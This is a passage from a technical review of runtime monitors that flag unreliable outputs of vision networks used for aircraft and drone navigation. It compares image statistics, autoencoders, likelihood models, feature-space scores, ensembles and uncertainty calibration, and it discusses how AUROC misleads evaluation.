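That is a large improvement from a few simple comparisons, but its size depends on the mix of flights. Half of the flights deliberately broke a limit, some by a wide margin, such as 80 m against a maximum of 50 m. The results therefore do not show whether errors start to increase at 50 m or well above it. The improvement also comes from excluding images, and the researchers did not report how many of the 587 were excluded. A position network may respond differently to height and tilt, so these figures do not carry over to navigation.

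The last flight tested the image statistics. Three layers of transparent adhesive tape on the lens simulated a blurred camera, while height, speed and angle stayed within the limits, so the flight rules alone would have accepted the images. Brightness, saturation and entropy looked much the same as on the other flights, but the edge score never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, which barely changes the average brightness but smooths out the abrupt changes that the Laplace filter detects.

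Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.1 would have separated the two groups perfectly. But three layers of tape are a severe fault, and a thin smear or a few raindrops might leave the edge score in the normal range. A threshold tuned over an airfield might also reject sharp images of sand or calm water, which have few edges.

Software marked the network's detections as trustworthy only when both the flight rules and the image statistics allowed it. An operator on the ground saw the result on the video stream, but the monitors did not control the drone.

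### Reconstruction error

Learned monitors can respond to content that simple averages miss. One common type is the autoencoder, a network in two parts. The encoder $g$ compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, and the decoder $h$ rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train both parts on familiar images until the rebuilt image $\hat{x} = h(g(x))$ closely matches the original. The anomaly score is the average squared difference over the $n$ pixel values:

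$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(x_j - \hat{x}_j\right)^2.$$

The short list is meant to have room only for the patterns that recur in training, so that unfamiliar images come back distorted, but often they don't. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes many reports of autoencoders that rebuilt unfamiliar images even better than familiar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, warns against reading the reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

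Bouman and Heskes (2025) explain the failure mathematically in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. For example, if the training data consists of pairs of equal values between 0 and 10, an autoencoder can compress each pair to its average and rebuild the pair by writing the average twice. It then rebuilds both (3, 3) and (1000, 1000) perfectly, although (1000, 1000) is far from anything in training. It rebuilds (3, 4) as (3.5, 3.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25. The monitor would therefore rank (1000, 1000) as less anomalous than (3, 4), which is much closer to the training data.

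The same holds for any linear autoencoder. It keeps $d$ directions in the data, which form the columns of a matrix $V$ with $V^{\top}V = I$, and rebuilds an example $x$, written as a row, as $xVV^{\top}$. For any point $a = cV^{\top}$ built from those directions,

$$aVV^{\top} = cV^{\top}VV^{\top} = cV^{\top} = a.$$

The error is zero however large $c$ is, so the autoencoder perfectly rebuilds some points at any distance from the training data. Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but Bouman and Heskes found the same behaviour in them, including on real images. They also found low errors in the gaps between separate groups of training data. Compressing the image further did not solve the problem.

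Reconstruction error can still work when unfamiliar objects stand out. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) tested it on a simulated lunar ground vehicle whose perception network had been trained without images of astronauts or human-made obstacles. The method used the error to estimate the probability that an image came from the training distribution, then multiplied this by the network's own confidence. When this combined score was low, the vehicle backed up and turned.

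Over 50 trials, the share with a collision fell from 70% to 4%, but in 90% of trials the vehicle ran out of time before reaching its goal. The score covered the whole image, so it did not show where the obstacle was. Pohland and Tomlin then trained a second model to fill in missing parts of an image, and scored each region by how closely the result matched the original. With both scores, and a planner that avoided poorly matched regions, the vehicle reached its goal in every trial and still collided in only 4%. Map matching might similarly benefit from ignoring an unfamiliar part of the ground and matching the rest.

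### Likelihood under a generative model

Another approach is to estimate the probability density of images directly and reject those with low density. A normalising flow does this with an invertible function $g$, trained to turn familiar images into random noise with a standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. The density of an image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal{N}\left(g(x);\,0, I\right) + \log\left|\det J_g(x)\right|,$$

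where the last term, computed from the matrix $J_g$ of derivatives of $g$, accounts for how much $g$ stretches the space around $x$.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39, so the model rated the unfamiliar images as more likely. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about $2^{3300}$ in density.

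A flow trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other types of generative model made the same errors. The effect was not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the difference partly to the averages and variances of the pixel values in the two datasets.

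For example, suppose familiar images were random draws from a standard normal distribution with 3,072 values, centred on plain mid-grey. Nearly every draw would lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units from the centre, even though the density at the centre is $e^{1536}$ times higher than at that distance. A uniform mid-grey image would therefore have the highest likelihood, although it looks like none of the familiar images. Thick fog turns the view nearly uniform grey, so it might make a likelihood-based camera monitor score an image as safer.

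One proposed fix is to reject images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested this and found cases where it cannot work. For a normalizing flow trained on photographs of faces, the likelihoods of animal and vehicle images overlapped so closely with those of new faces that no threshold could reliably separate the two groups.

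### Density models on pretrained features

Density models can also work on features in place of pixels. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, passed road images through large vision models that other developers had already trained on broad collections of pictures. Each image became a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers, and the researchers fitted a density model to the lists from the training images. One choice was a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of $K$ normal distributions:

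$$p(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(f;\,\mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

With $K = 1$ this ranks images exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does, and a larger $K$ allows for several clusters, such as snow and forest. The other main choice was a normalising flow.

The familiar images came from Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, except in the tests with real weather, which used clear-weather images from another driving dataset. For each test, the researchers set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that were also accepted. The table gives this share for a flow on features from two pretrained models, Grounding DINO and CLIP.

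| Unfamiliar images | Missed with Grounding DINO | Missed with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects lying on the road | 16% | 37% |
| Artificially inserted objects | 2% | 43% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 0% | 21% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |

Grounding DINO did better on most tests, but missed about a third of the images with light fog or real rain. The real rain images mostly show wet roads after a shower, and the monitor caught nearly every image with artificial drops on the lens. Missing light fog is harmless if the network still performs well in it, but these percentages don't measure that.

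The miss rate depended on both the features and the density model. With features from a network of the same design as Grounding DINO's image encoder, but trained only on the standard ImageNet collection, the monitor missed 44% of the real objects and 53% of the inserted ones. With Grounding DINO's features, replacing the flow with a Gaussian mixture raised the miss rate to 32% for real objects and 58% for inserted ones. Keser and colleagues also tried features from autoencoders trained on the street scenes, but every version missed at least 56% of the images with real objects.

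However, large models are slow. On a data-centre graphics processor, the better of the two monitors could extract features from only about 16 full-resolution images per second, and a drone's computer is usually much weaker. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames or shrinking the images. Fast flight limits how many frames can be skipped, and shrinking can hide small objects. All of their images came from roads, so performance on aerial views is unknown. Features that capture what a scene contains may also be insensitive to exactly where things are, which a pose network depends on.

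Keser and colleagues also checked whether the monitor's score predicts errors. They took a network trained on the German streets to label every pixel by type, such as road or car, and ran it on images from India. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 43.6% on all the images. It rose to 44.7% on the three-quarters that the monitor rated most familiar, 46.9% on the most familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The network was therefore more accurate on more familiar images, but discarding three images in four raised the overlap by less than six percentage points. At the threshold that accepts 95% of German images, the monitor would have rejected practically every image from India, including those the network handled best.

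## Monitors that examine the network's internal signals and stated uncertainty

Some monitors use the confidence attached to the network's output, the values in its inner layers, or an estimate of its error that it has been trained to produce. Unlike checks of brightness or edges, these monitors can respond when a particular network mishandles an image that looks ordinary. They need access to the network's internals, and some need retraining or several runs per image.

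### Confidence scores from a classifier

A classifier chooses among a fixed list of answers. Its last layer gives each class $c$ a number $z_c$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The simplest monitor takes the largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability, and rejects the answer if it falls below a threshold.

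Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 5 give a top probability of 0.993, and so do logits of 2 and −3, although the lower pair may mean that the network found little evidence for either class. The energy score keeps that information:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The energy is about −10 for the first pair and −2 for the second. Higher energy means a less trustworthy answer, so a threshold at −5 would reject only the second.

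Neither score reliably gives the probability that the network is right. Suppose a network tells runways from roads by a single feature $v$, with logits $v$ for runway and $-v$ for road, and that $v$ stayed between −2 and 2 in training. An unfamiliar image with $v = 10$ gets a runway probability of 0.999999998 and an energy of −10. The probability is higher and the energy lower than for any training image, so a monitor using either score would treat the unfamiliar image as safer than all of them.

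### Distances and ranges in feature space

Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of numbers that an image $x$ produces in one of the network's inner layers, known as its features. The Mahalanobis distance, which DLR applied to brightness and similar properties, works on features too. For a classifier, designers compute the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then measure the distance to the closest class:

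$$s(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour score does not need the features to form compact clusters. Designers store the features of the training images, and the score is the distance from the new image to the $k$-th closest of them, $\varphi_{(k)}$:

$$s(x) = \left\|\varphi(x) - \varphi_{(k)}\right\|.$$

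With $k = 1$, a single odd training image makes everything near it look familiar, so designers usually choose a larger $k$. The monitor would also have to store the training features and search them for every frame. For the roughly 110,000 images of LARD 2.0, at 384 four-byte numbers per image, the features would take up about 170 MB.

A box monitor stores much less. For each feature $i$ it keeps the smallest value $l_i$ and the largest value $u_i$ from training, and it accepts a new image if

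$$l_i \le \varphi_i(x) \le u_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Checking whether an input falls inside the box takes two comparisons per feature, but the box ignores how features vary together. If two features always rise together from 0 to 1, the training images lie along a diagonal, yet the box also accepts (0, 1), which is far from all of them. Grouping the training features into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster removes some of this empty space.

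One extreme training image can also stretch a box permanently. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, avoid this by setting each neuron's range from the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its activation. The range extends roughly two standard deviations either side of the mean, where they expect about 95% of the neuron's values on familiar images to fall. If every neuron had to stay within its range, a network with 100 independent neurons would pass only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of familiar images. They therefore use the share of neurons outside their ranges as the anomaly score.

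### Networks that output positions or image matches

Most of these scores are designed for classifiers, as Dario and colleagues point out, and researchers have proposed very few for object detectors. A network that outputs coordinates has no class probabilities to threshold.

Some position networks do score candidate locations internally, however. The runway network in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* divides the image into 256 patches. For each runway corner it gives every patch $p$ a softmax weight $\alpha_p$ and returns the weighted average of the patch centres $c_p$:

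$$\hat{y} = \sum_p \alpha_p\, c_p.$$

If such a network split its weight equally between the corners of two parallel runways, it would mark a point halfway between them, where there is no corner at all. The coordinates would not reveal this, but the spread of the weights would:

$$C = \sum_p \alpha_p\,(c_p - \hat{y})(c_p - \hat{y})^{\top}.$$

*MomentBA* (2026) uses the same idea in visual odometry. It converts the spread of similarity scores around a matched point into a covariance, without an extra network to predict it. The scores form a compact peak at the corner of a roof, but on a straight roof edge the peak stretches along the edge, so the covariance is larger in that direction. This improved rotation accuracy over both fixed uncertainties and uncertainties that were equal in all directions.

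In map matching, a softmax over candidate map positions scores them only relative to one another. The probabilities therefore add up to 1 even when the true position lies outside the search area, and one wrong candidate may receive nearly all the probability. The energy score is more useful here because it falls when the similarities are high overall and rises when every candidate matches poorly.

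Distance and box scores can work without classes, with some adjustment. Hashemi and colleagues dropped the division by class for their object detector because one street image can contain cars, pedestrians and signs. In a pose network, features change with the pose itself. A runway covers a few pixels from far away and much of the frame shortly before landing, so a single average over all distances matches neither view. Designers could group the training images by distance and compare each new image with the group that matches its estimated distance, but a badly wrong estimate would select the wrong group.

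| Score | Needs classes? | Change for a position or matching network |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Yes | Apply it to candidate positions, if the network scores them |
| Energy | Yes | Same, keeping the overall level of similarity |
| Mahalanobis distance | No, but often one mean per class | One mean, or one per group of poses |
| Nearest neighbour | No | Choose a layer that preserves position |
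| Box or activation range | No, but often one box per class | One box, or one per cluster |

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance* takes a different route and checks whether the features that the network relies on are present at all. An algorithm first writes the features of each patch as a combination of at most eight "atoms" from a learned dictionary of 512. Atoms that are active about equally often in all four rendering styles of the dataset count as content, such as runway edges and markings. The rest count as style, such as the colouring of one simulator. A small model then computes the probability that the image is in scope,

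$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j)}},$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if atom $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. The training forces $b \le 0$ and $\beta_j \ge 0$. With no atoms active the probability is therefore at most one half, and each active atom can only raise it.

Using about 34 atoms, the monitor ranked an image containing a runway above one without in 96% of pairs, and 78% of the selected atoms were content atoms. But the negative examples were crops that left out all four runway corners, and recognising these is much easier than recognising a corner a few pixels out of place. According to the paper, errors above two pixels can shift the estimated pose by hundreds of metres.

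### How closely the scores follow real errors

The best argument for monitoring the network's internal features comes from ordinary images. Dario and colleagues built a box monitor from the features of correct runway detections and compared it with a monitor of brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. The network made errors on about 20% (some 447) of 2,212 synthetic images of runways it had not trained on.

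| Monitor | Errors caught | Correctly handled images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Box on network features | about 88 | about 146 |
| Image statistics | about 91 | about 332 |

The box monitor caught nearly as many errors as the other monitor while rejecting fewer than half as many good images, but both missed four out of five errors. The box monitor also needed little extra computation because the network had already computed the features.

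On corrupted images the order reversed. The box monitor caught about 34% of the network's errors under the strongest artificial brightening, 27% under the heaviest fog and 21% under the heaviest defocus blur. The image statistics caught at least 96% in each case, but they rejected almost everything. The box monitor may have caught fewer errors because it examines the features of detections, and it has none to examine if noise or blur makes the network miss the runway altogether.

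Hashemi and colleagues tested their activation ranges on an object detector trained on Cityscapes, the German street scenes. They set the threshold to reject about 5% of familiar images and used 100 images for each condition. With the better of two monitored layers, the results were:

| Images | Rejected, of 100 |
|---|---|
| New Cityscapes images | 3 |
| Weak random noise | 7 |
| Medium random noise | 91 |
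| Strong random noise | 100 |
| Two other driving datasets | 100 each |

The weak noise made the detector miss many objects, though it still found large ones, so the monitor failed to flag a real drop in detection performance. But it rejected every image from KITTI, a dataset that also shows driving in a German city. Hashemi and colleagues did not report how well the detector handled those images. If the detector worked well on them, the monitor was reacting to a harmless change of camera or processing, and an operator who fitted a new camera to an aircraft could face an alarm on every frame.

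### Training a network to predict its own error

A network can also learn to state how large its error is likely to be. Designers give it two outputs for each quantity, an estimate $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and train both with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2,$$

where $y$ is the true value. The first term punishes errors that are large compared with the stated variance. The second stops the network from escaping that punishment by stating a huge variance every time. For a given error $e$, the loss is smallest at $\sigma^2 = e^2$.

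For an error of 10 m, stating $\sigma = 10$ m gives a loss of 2.8. Overstating $\sigma$ by a factor of five, at 50 m, raises the loss to 3.9, while understating it by the same factor, at 2 m, raises it to 13.2. Training therefore penalizes overconfidence heavily, but only on the training images.

When a network has several outputs, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. Klushyn and colleagues use one for runway corners, as does the landing system of Valentin and colleagues. A navigation filter can use this matrix directly as its measurement covariance $R$, which gives uncertain estimates less weight without an explicit alarm.

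### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A predicted variance describes difficulty that the training data contained, such as blur or a distant runway. Ensembles try to capture something else, namely how much the answer depends on accidents of training. Designers train $M$ networks separately from different random starting points and run all of them on each image. If network $m$ returns $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average estimate, the combined variance is

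$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2.$$

Suppose five networks each output a standard deviation of 3 m. If their estimates of the aircraft's position along its track are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 m, the combined standard deviation is 3.3 m. If the estimates are 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160 m, it is about 43 m, even though each network still outputs 3 m.

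*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) notes that ensembles have repeatedly performed strongly in comparisons. However, an ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation and memory of a single network.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing this in flight. The computer runs the network on the same image several times, with different neurons off each time, and uses the spread of the answers to estimate uncertainty.

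Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, tested this approach on a network that labels aerial images so that a drone can avoid roads and buildings. Their basic monitor re-examined each proposed landing zone at full resolution. It rejected 82% of unsafe zones and 10.5% of safe ones, and took about 2 seconds per image. With ten dropout runs added, it still rejected 82% of unsafe zones, but it rejected 10.7% of safe ones and took about 35 seconds. Under fog, blur and camera faults, adding the dropout runs also changed the share of unsafe zones rejected by less than half a percentage point.

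Dropout did poorly, but the test was not entirely fair because the network had only two dropout layers. The theory behind the method assumes one after every layer.

### Calibration and sharpness

A network's stated uncertainties are calibrated if they match how often errors of each size occur. If the network states a 90% limit for each error, about 90% of the errors should fall within their limits. Sharpness is how narrow the limits are, whether or not they are calibrated.

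Suppose a map matcher makes 50 fixes over towns and 50 over fields. Over towns, 45 errors are below 10 m. Over fields, 45 are below 50 m and 40 are below 40 m. Three methods each state a 90% limit for every fix:

| Method | Limit over towns | Limit over fields | Errors inside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m | 40 m | 90 of 100 |
| B | 10 m | 50 m | 90 of 100 |
| C | 5 m | 25 m | 60 of 100 |

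A and B are calibrated over the whole set. B is sharper, with an average limit of 30 m compared with 40 m for A, and only B helps a filter separate reliable fixes from unreliable ones. C is the sharpest of the three, but it is overconfident.

A's average can also mislead. All 50 town errors fall inside its limit but only 40 of the 50 field errors do, so A is overconfident over fields, where the matcher is weak. B can also be overconfident if the aircraft flies over terrain that the test did not include, such as snow or desert.

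### Visual odometry that predicts its own covariance

Many odometry systems give every matched point the same uncertainty or set it by a simple rule. *MAC-VO* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a trained network to predict it. The system uses a stereo camera, which has two lenses a fixed distance apart and so can measure depth as well as direction. For each pixel, the network estimates how far the point moved between frames and a variance for that movement. It is trained with the likelihood loss above. The software discards points whose uncertainty exceeds 1.5 times the frame's median. On one road recording, this removed every candidate point on a moving vehicle.

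The next step turns pixel uncertainty into uncertainty in space. A point that appears $u - c_x$ pixels to the side of the image centre, at depth $d$, lies $(u-c_x)\,d/f$ to the side of the camera. An error in depth therefore also shifts the point sideways, and the two errors have the covariance

$$\sigma_{xz} = \frac{\sigma_d^2\,(u - c_x)}{f}.$$

If the focal length is 600 pixels and a point is 300 pixels off centre, a depth error of 1 m shifts the point's estimated position along the line of sight, which also moves it 0.5 m sideways. The software then finds the camera movement that best aligns the points, giving less weight to uncertain ones.

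Qiu and colleagues trained the uncertainty part of MAC-VO on TartanAir, a collection of simulated scenes, and used the same network everywhere without retuning. The table compares MAC-VO's average position error per frame with that of the best full mapping system they tested. Unlike MAC-VO, such systems also refine their estimates over many frames.

| Test data | MAC-VO | Best mapping system |
|---|---|---|
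| EuRoC: real flights by a small indoor drone | 0.24 cm | 0.24 cm |
| KITTI: real drives by car | 4.2 cm | 2.6 cm |
| TartanAir v2 Hard: simulated darkness and fast motion | 1.4 cm | 3.7 cm |

In a simulated lunar landscape, part of the hard set, the error was 0.85 cm compared with 4.85 cm. These are meaningful tests of performance under unfamiliar conditions, particularly the move from simulation to real cameras. The learned covariance greatly reduced the error. On the hard set, weighting all points equally raised the error from 1.4 to 6.8 cm, and ignoring the correlation between depth and sideways errors raised it to 4.6 cm.

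Good accuracy does not prove that the uncertainties are calibrated, however. The software minimises

$$\sum_i r_i^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the remaining mismatch of point $i$ and $\Sigma_i$ its covariance. Multiplying every $\Sigma_i$ by 100 divides the whole sum by 100 and leaves the best movement where it was. The accuracy figures therefore test whether the network ranks points correctly, and say little about whether a stated centimetre is a real one.

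Fei, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-I²*, tested the size directly. They computed the covariance of the estimated movement from the point covariances,

$$\Sigma_T \approx \Big(\sum_i J_i^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,J_i\Big)^{-1},$$

where $J_i$ describes how the mismatch of point $i$ responds to a small change in the movement. They then grouped the estimates from EuRoC by predicted uncertainty and compared each group's average error with the prediction. The two agreed closely, although the visual network had trained only on simulated scenes. An average says little about rare, very large errors, though, and those are the ones that endanger an aircraft.

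AirIMU, an earlier network that predicts uncertainty for inertial sensors, was overconfident on recordings outside its training set. Fei and colleagues divided their training recordings in two, trained their whole network on one part, and then adjusted only its uncertainty outputs on the other. The adjusted uncertainties matched the actual errors on five further recordings. All five were new flights, but they used the same drone and the same few rooms as the training recordings.

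Getting the size of the stated uncertainty right matters most when a system combines sensors. Fei and colleagues estimated a drone's starting velocity from camera and inertial data together. With arbitrary fixed covariances for both sensors, the error was 0.021 m/s. Learning only the inertial covariance raised the error to 0.053 m/s, because the two sensors' uncertainties were no longer on comparable scales. Learning both reduced it to 0.018 m/s.

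Increasing the covariance also cannot correct a constant bias, such as that of a gyroscope that always reads slightly high. *LBDU-VIO* (2026) simulated a three-second loss of vision on EuRoC and tested learned corrections and learned noise levels separately and together. It links its results to the earlier finding that a learned covariance works best when a network has also corrected the sensor readings, and does not always help with raw readings.

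*Statistical Uncertainty Learning for Robust Visual-Inertial State Estimation* (2025) uses data from the current flight to estimate each landmark's uncertainty, based on how well its position agrees across several views. The estimates therefore depend less on how closely the flight resembles earlier data.

None of these tests resembles a long flight at altitude. Stereo depth in particular degrades quickly with distance, because the depth error is

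$$\sigma_d = \frac{d^2\,\sigma_{\text{disp}}}{b f},$$

where $b$ is the distance between the lenses and $\sigma_{\text{disp}}$ the error in the point's shift between the two pictures. With lenses 12 cm apart, a focal length of 600 pixels and an error of half a pixel, depth is uncertain by 17 cm at 5 m and by about 70 m at 100 m. Speed is another obstacle. MAC-VO processed about two frames per second on a powerful desktop graphics card, or 10.6 in a faster mode with 70% of the performance. Almost all of that time went into the matching network, and converting pixel uncertainties to spatial ones took less than a millisecond.

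### Uncertainty in map matching and place recognition

A map match may be in the right place but a few metres off, or it may be in the wrong place entirely. A single covariance describes the first kind of uncertainty well but the second badly.

For small errors, the software can propagate the uncertainty of the matched points through the pose solver, as in odometry. This assumes that the matches are broadly correct, but a hundred points matched to the wrong field can also fit each other well and yield a small covariance. *Observation Quality in DSM-Assisted Aerial Localization* (2026) deals with calibrating horizontal position uncertainty when software matches a drone image to an aerial picture and an elevation model. It keeps the matching method fixed so that only the uncertainty estimates affect the results. A standard correction leaves the position unchanged and rescales the stated uncertainty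 to fit the observed errors. If the errors on calibration flights are typically twice as large as stated, the software doubles every stated standard deviation. This corrects the average level, but if the original uncertainties did not distinguish good fixes from bad ones, the rescaled uncertainties will not either.

The study evaluates matching within a map region supplied in advance and does not track errors over time, so it does not test whether the aircraft is searching the right region. It also describes RIC-Loc, which ranks likely failures by combining the geometric covariance with the spread of poses caused by the reference data. If the estimated position moves far when the reference changes, the match was probably fragile.

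Visual place recognition chooses the region. A network turns the camera image and each stored map tile into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and picks the tile whose descriptor is closest to the image's. The distance between these two descriptors is a natural anomaly score, but a small distance does not prove that the place is right, since another tile may match almost as well. A monitor can also compare the best match with the best match from elsewhere on the map. It should ignore neighbouring tiles in this comparison because they often overlap and look alike, which does no harm. If the five best matches lie within 50 m of each other on the ground, they indicate one place, but if they are scattered over 3 km, the image is ambiguous however close the best match is.

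A particle filter can handle such ambiguity by keeping many possible positions instead of choosing one immediately. *SASGeo* (2026), which proposes matching camera views to maps of roads, buildings and water, cites earlier systems that use particle filters for this. The filter moves each possible position, or particle, according to the measured motion and weights it by how well the map there fits the current image. If two fields look similar, a group of particles remains at each until a road or river rules one out. An ordinary Kalman filter would have to average the two groups into a single position, which might lie between the fields.

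### How confident errors get through

A monitor that uses a network's features cannot recover information the network has discarded. The runway network described above takes in 150,528 pixel values, but its monitor uses a summary of 384 numbers, so many different images must have nearly the same summary. If an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, any distance, box or energy score computed from those features is the same for both. This is why the distance score that Li and colleagues tested barely separated dogs from familiar images. Features from an earlier layer preserve more of the image, but also more irrelevant detail that can cause false alarms.

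Predicted variance has a different weakness, because the loss function shapes it only where there are training images, and elsewhere nothing forces it to grow. The problem appears even on test images from the same dataset, where the runway network had an average corner error of 4.4 pixels, compared with 1.6 pixels on its training images. A variance output fitted perfectly to the training errors would have understated the test errors by a factor of almost three. Adjusting the variance on images kept apart from training, as Fei and colleagues did, can correct this, but it will not make the variance reliable in fog if those images were all clear.

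Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. Write the error of network $m$ as $b + \varepsilon_m$, where $b$ is common to all members and $\varepsilon_m$ is its own. The difference between that network and the ensemble's average is then

$$(b + \varepsilon_m) - (b + \bar\varepsilon) = \varepsilon_m - \bar\varepsilon.$$

An error shared by all members of an ensemble cancels when their outputs are compared, so their disagreement does not reveal it. If five map matchers all choose the same wrong field 250 m away and differ by only a metre or two, the ensemble's stated standard deviation is about 3 m. In the earlier Kalman filter example, where the inertial prediction was uncertain by 100 m, a gate at three standard deviations would still accept the match, and the estimate would now move almost the full 250 m.

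Training the members on different data or giving them different designs can make $b$ smaller, but this does not help if they all rely on the same outdated map or if two fields look identical from the air.

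## Measuring a monitor by errors caught and navigation lost

A monitor is worth using if it prevents more harm by stopping wrong estimates than it causes by withholding good ones. Most published results on OOD detectors report how well a detector separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, which measures neither effect. A detector can separate them well and still catch a network's errors no better than chance.

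### What the standard benchmark score measures

The standard score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). As a designer lowers the alarm threshold, the detector catches more OOD images but also rejects more familiar ones, and the curve plots one share against the other. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher anomaly score $s$ than a random familiar image, with ties counting half:

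$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{OOD}} > s_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{OOD}} = s_{\text{ID}}).$$

AUROC is 100% for a detector that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar images and 50% for one that guesses. If 99% of images are familiar, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses AUROC to avoid rewarding such a detector.

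A problem for flight safety is that the labels record only whether an image is OOD or familiar. AUROC can also measure error detection if the labels instead record whether the classifier's answer is wrong or right, but the two results can differ widely. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one image classifier. A detector called GRAM, which uses statistics from many of the network's layers, separated OOD images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 89.67%. It scored 50.03%, about the same as guessing, at separating the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. The maximum softmax probability, a much simpler score, reached 84.75% on that task.

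AUROC also averages over all thresholds, whereas a monitor in flight uses one. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) examined ODIN, a detector based on softmax probabilities, on a network trained with small photographs of animals and vehicles. ODIN's AUROC against photographs of house numbers was 89.9%. With the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images, it missed 51% of the house numbers. A second threshold reduced the misses to 17% but rejected almost 20% of familiar images.

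*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an AUROC computed from errors doesn't account for how often the network is wrong. A monitor can score 85% both on a network that errs on one image in a thousand and on one that errs on one in three, although it will let far more errors through with the second.

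A monitor's AUROC also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a monitor ranks errors perfectly in clear weather and perfectly in fog, but gives every foggy image a higher anomaly score than every clear one. If half the images in each condition are errors and the conditions are equally common, its AUROC on the whole set is only 75%, because a quarter of the comparisons are between an error in clear weather and a correct result in fog, and the monitor gets all of those wrong. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) uses similar examples to prove that one score can beat another in every condition and still lose on a mixture. It also compares confidence scores for an image classifier under 15 types of corruption. Of 14 comparisons with a consistent winner on one half of the data, 10 kept that winner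 on the other half under every possible mix, 3 remained undecided and 1 reversed under some mix. A benchmark with equal parts fog, blur and noise may therefore rank monitors differently than the mix of conditions in a winter of flying would.

One response is to score the detection of unfamiliar images and wrong answers together. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give the classifier one threshold for unfamiliarity and another for confidence, and count an acceptance as correct only if the image is familiar and the answer is right. They found that adding an OOD score to a confidence score helped when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but hardly at all when they were similar. Their scoring still counts accepting a correct answer on an unfamiliar image as a failure, which makes it the wrong measure for an aircraft that needs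 every good position fix it can get.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, start from what happens to the whole vehicle. Let $S$ be a score for how safe the events after an estimate are, and $M$ a score for how well the mission goes. The subscript $f$ stands for the network alone, $f,m$ for the network with its monitor, and $f^*$ for a network that is always right. Averaged over the operating conditions, the three measures are

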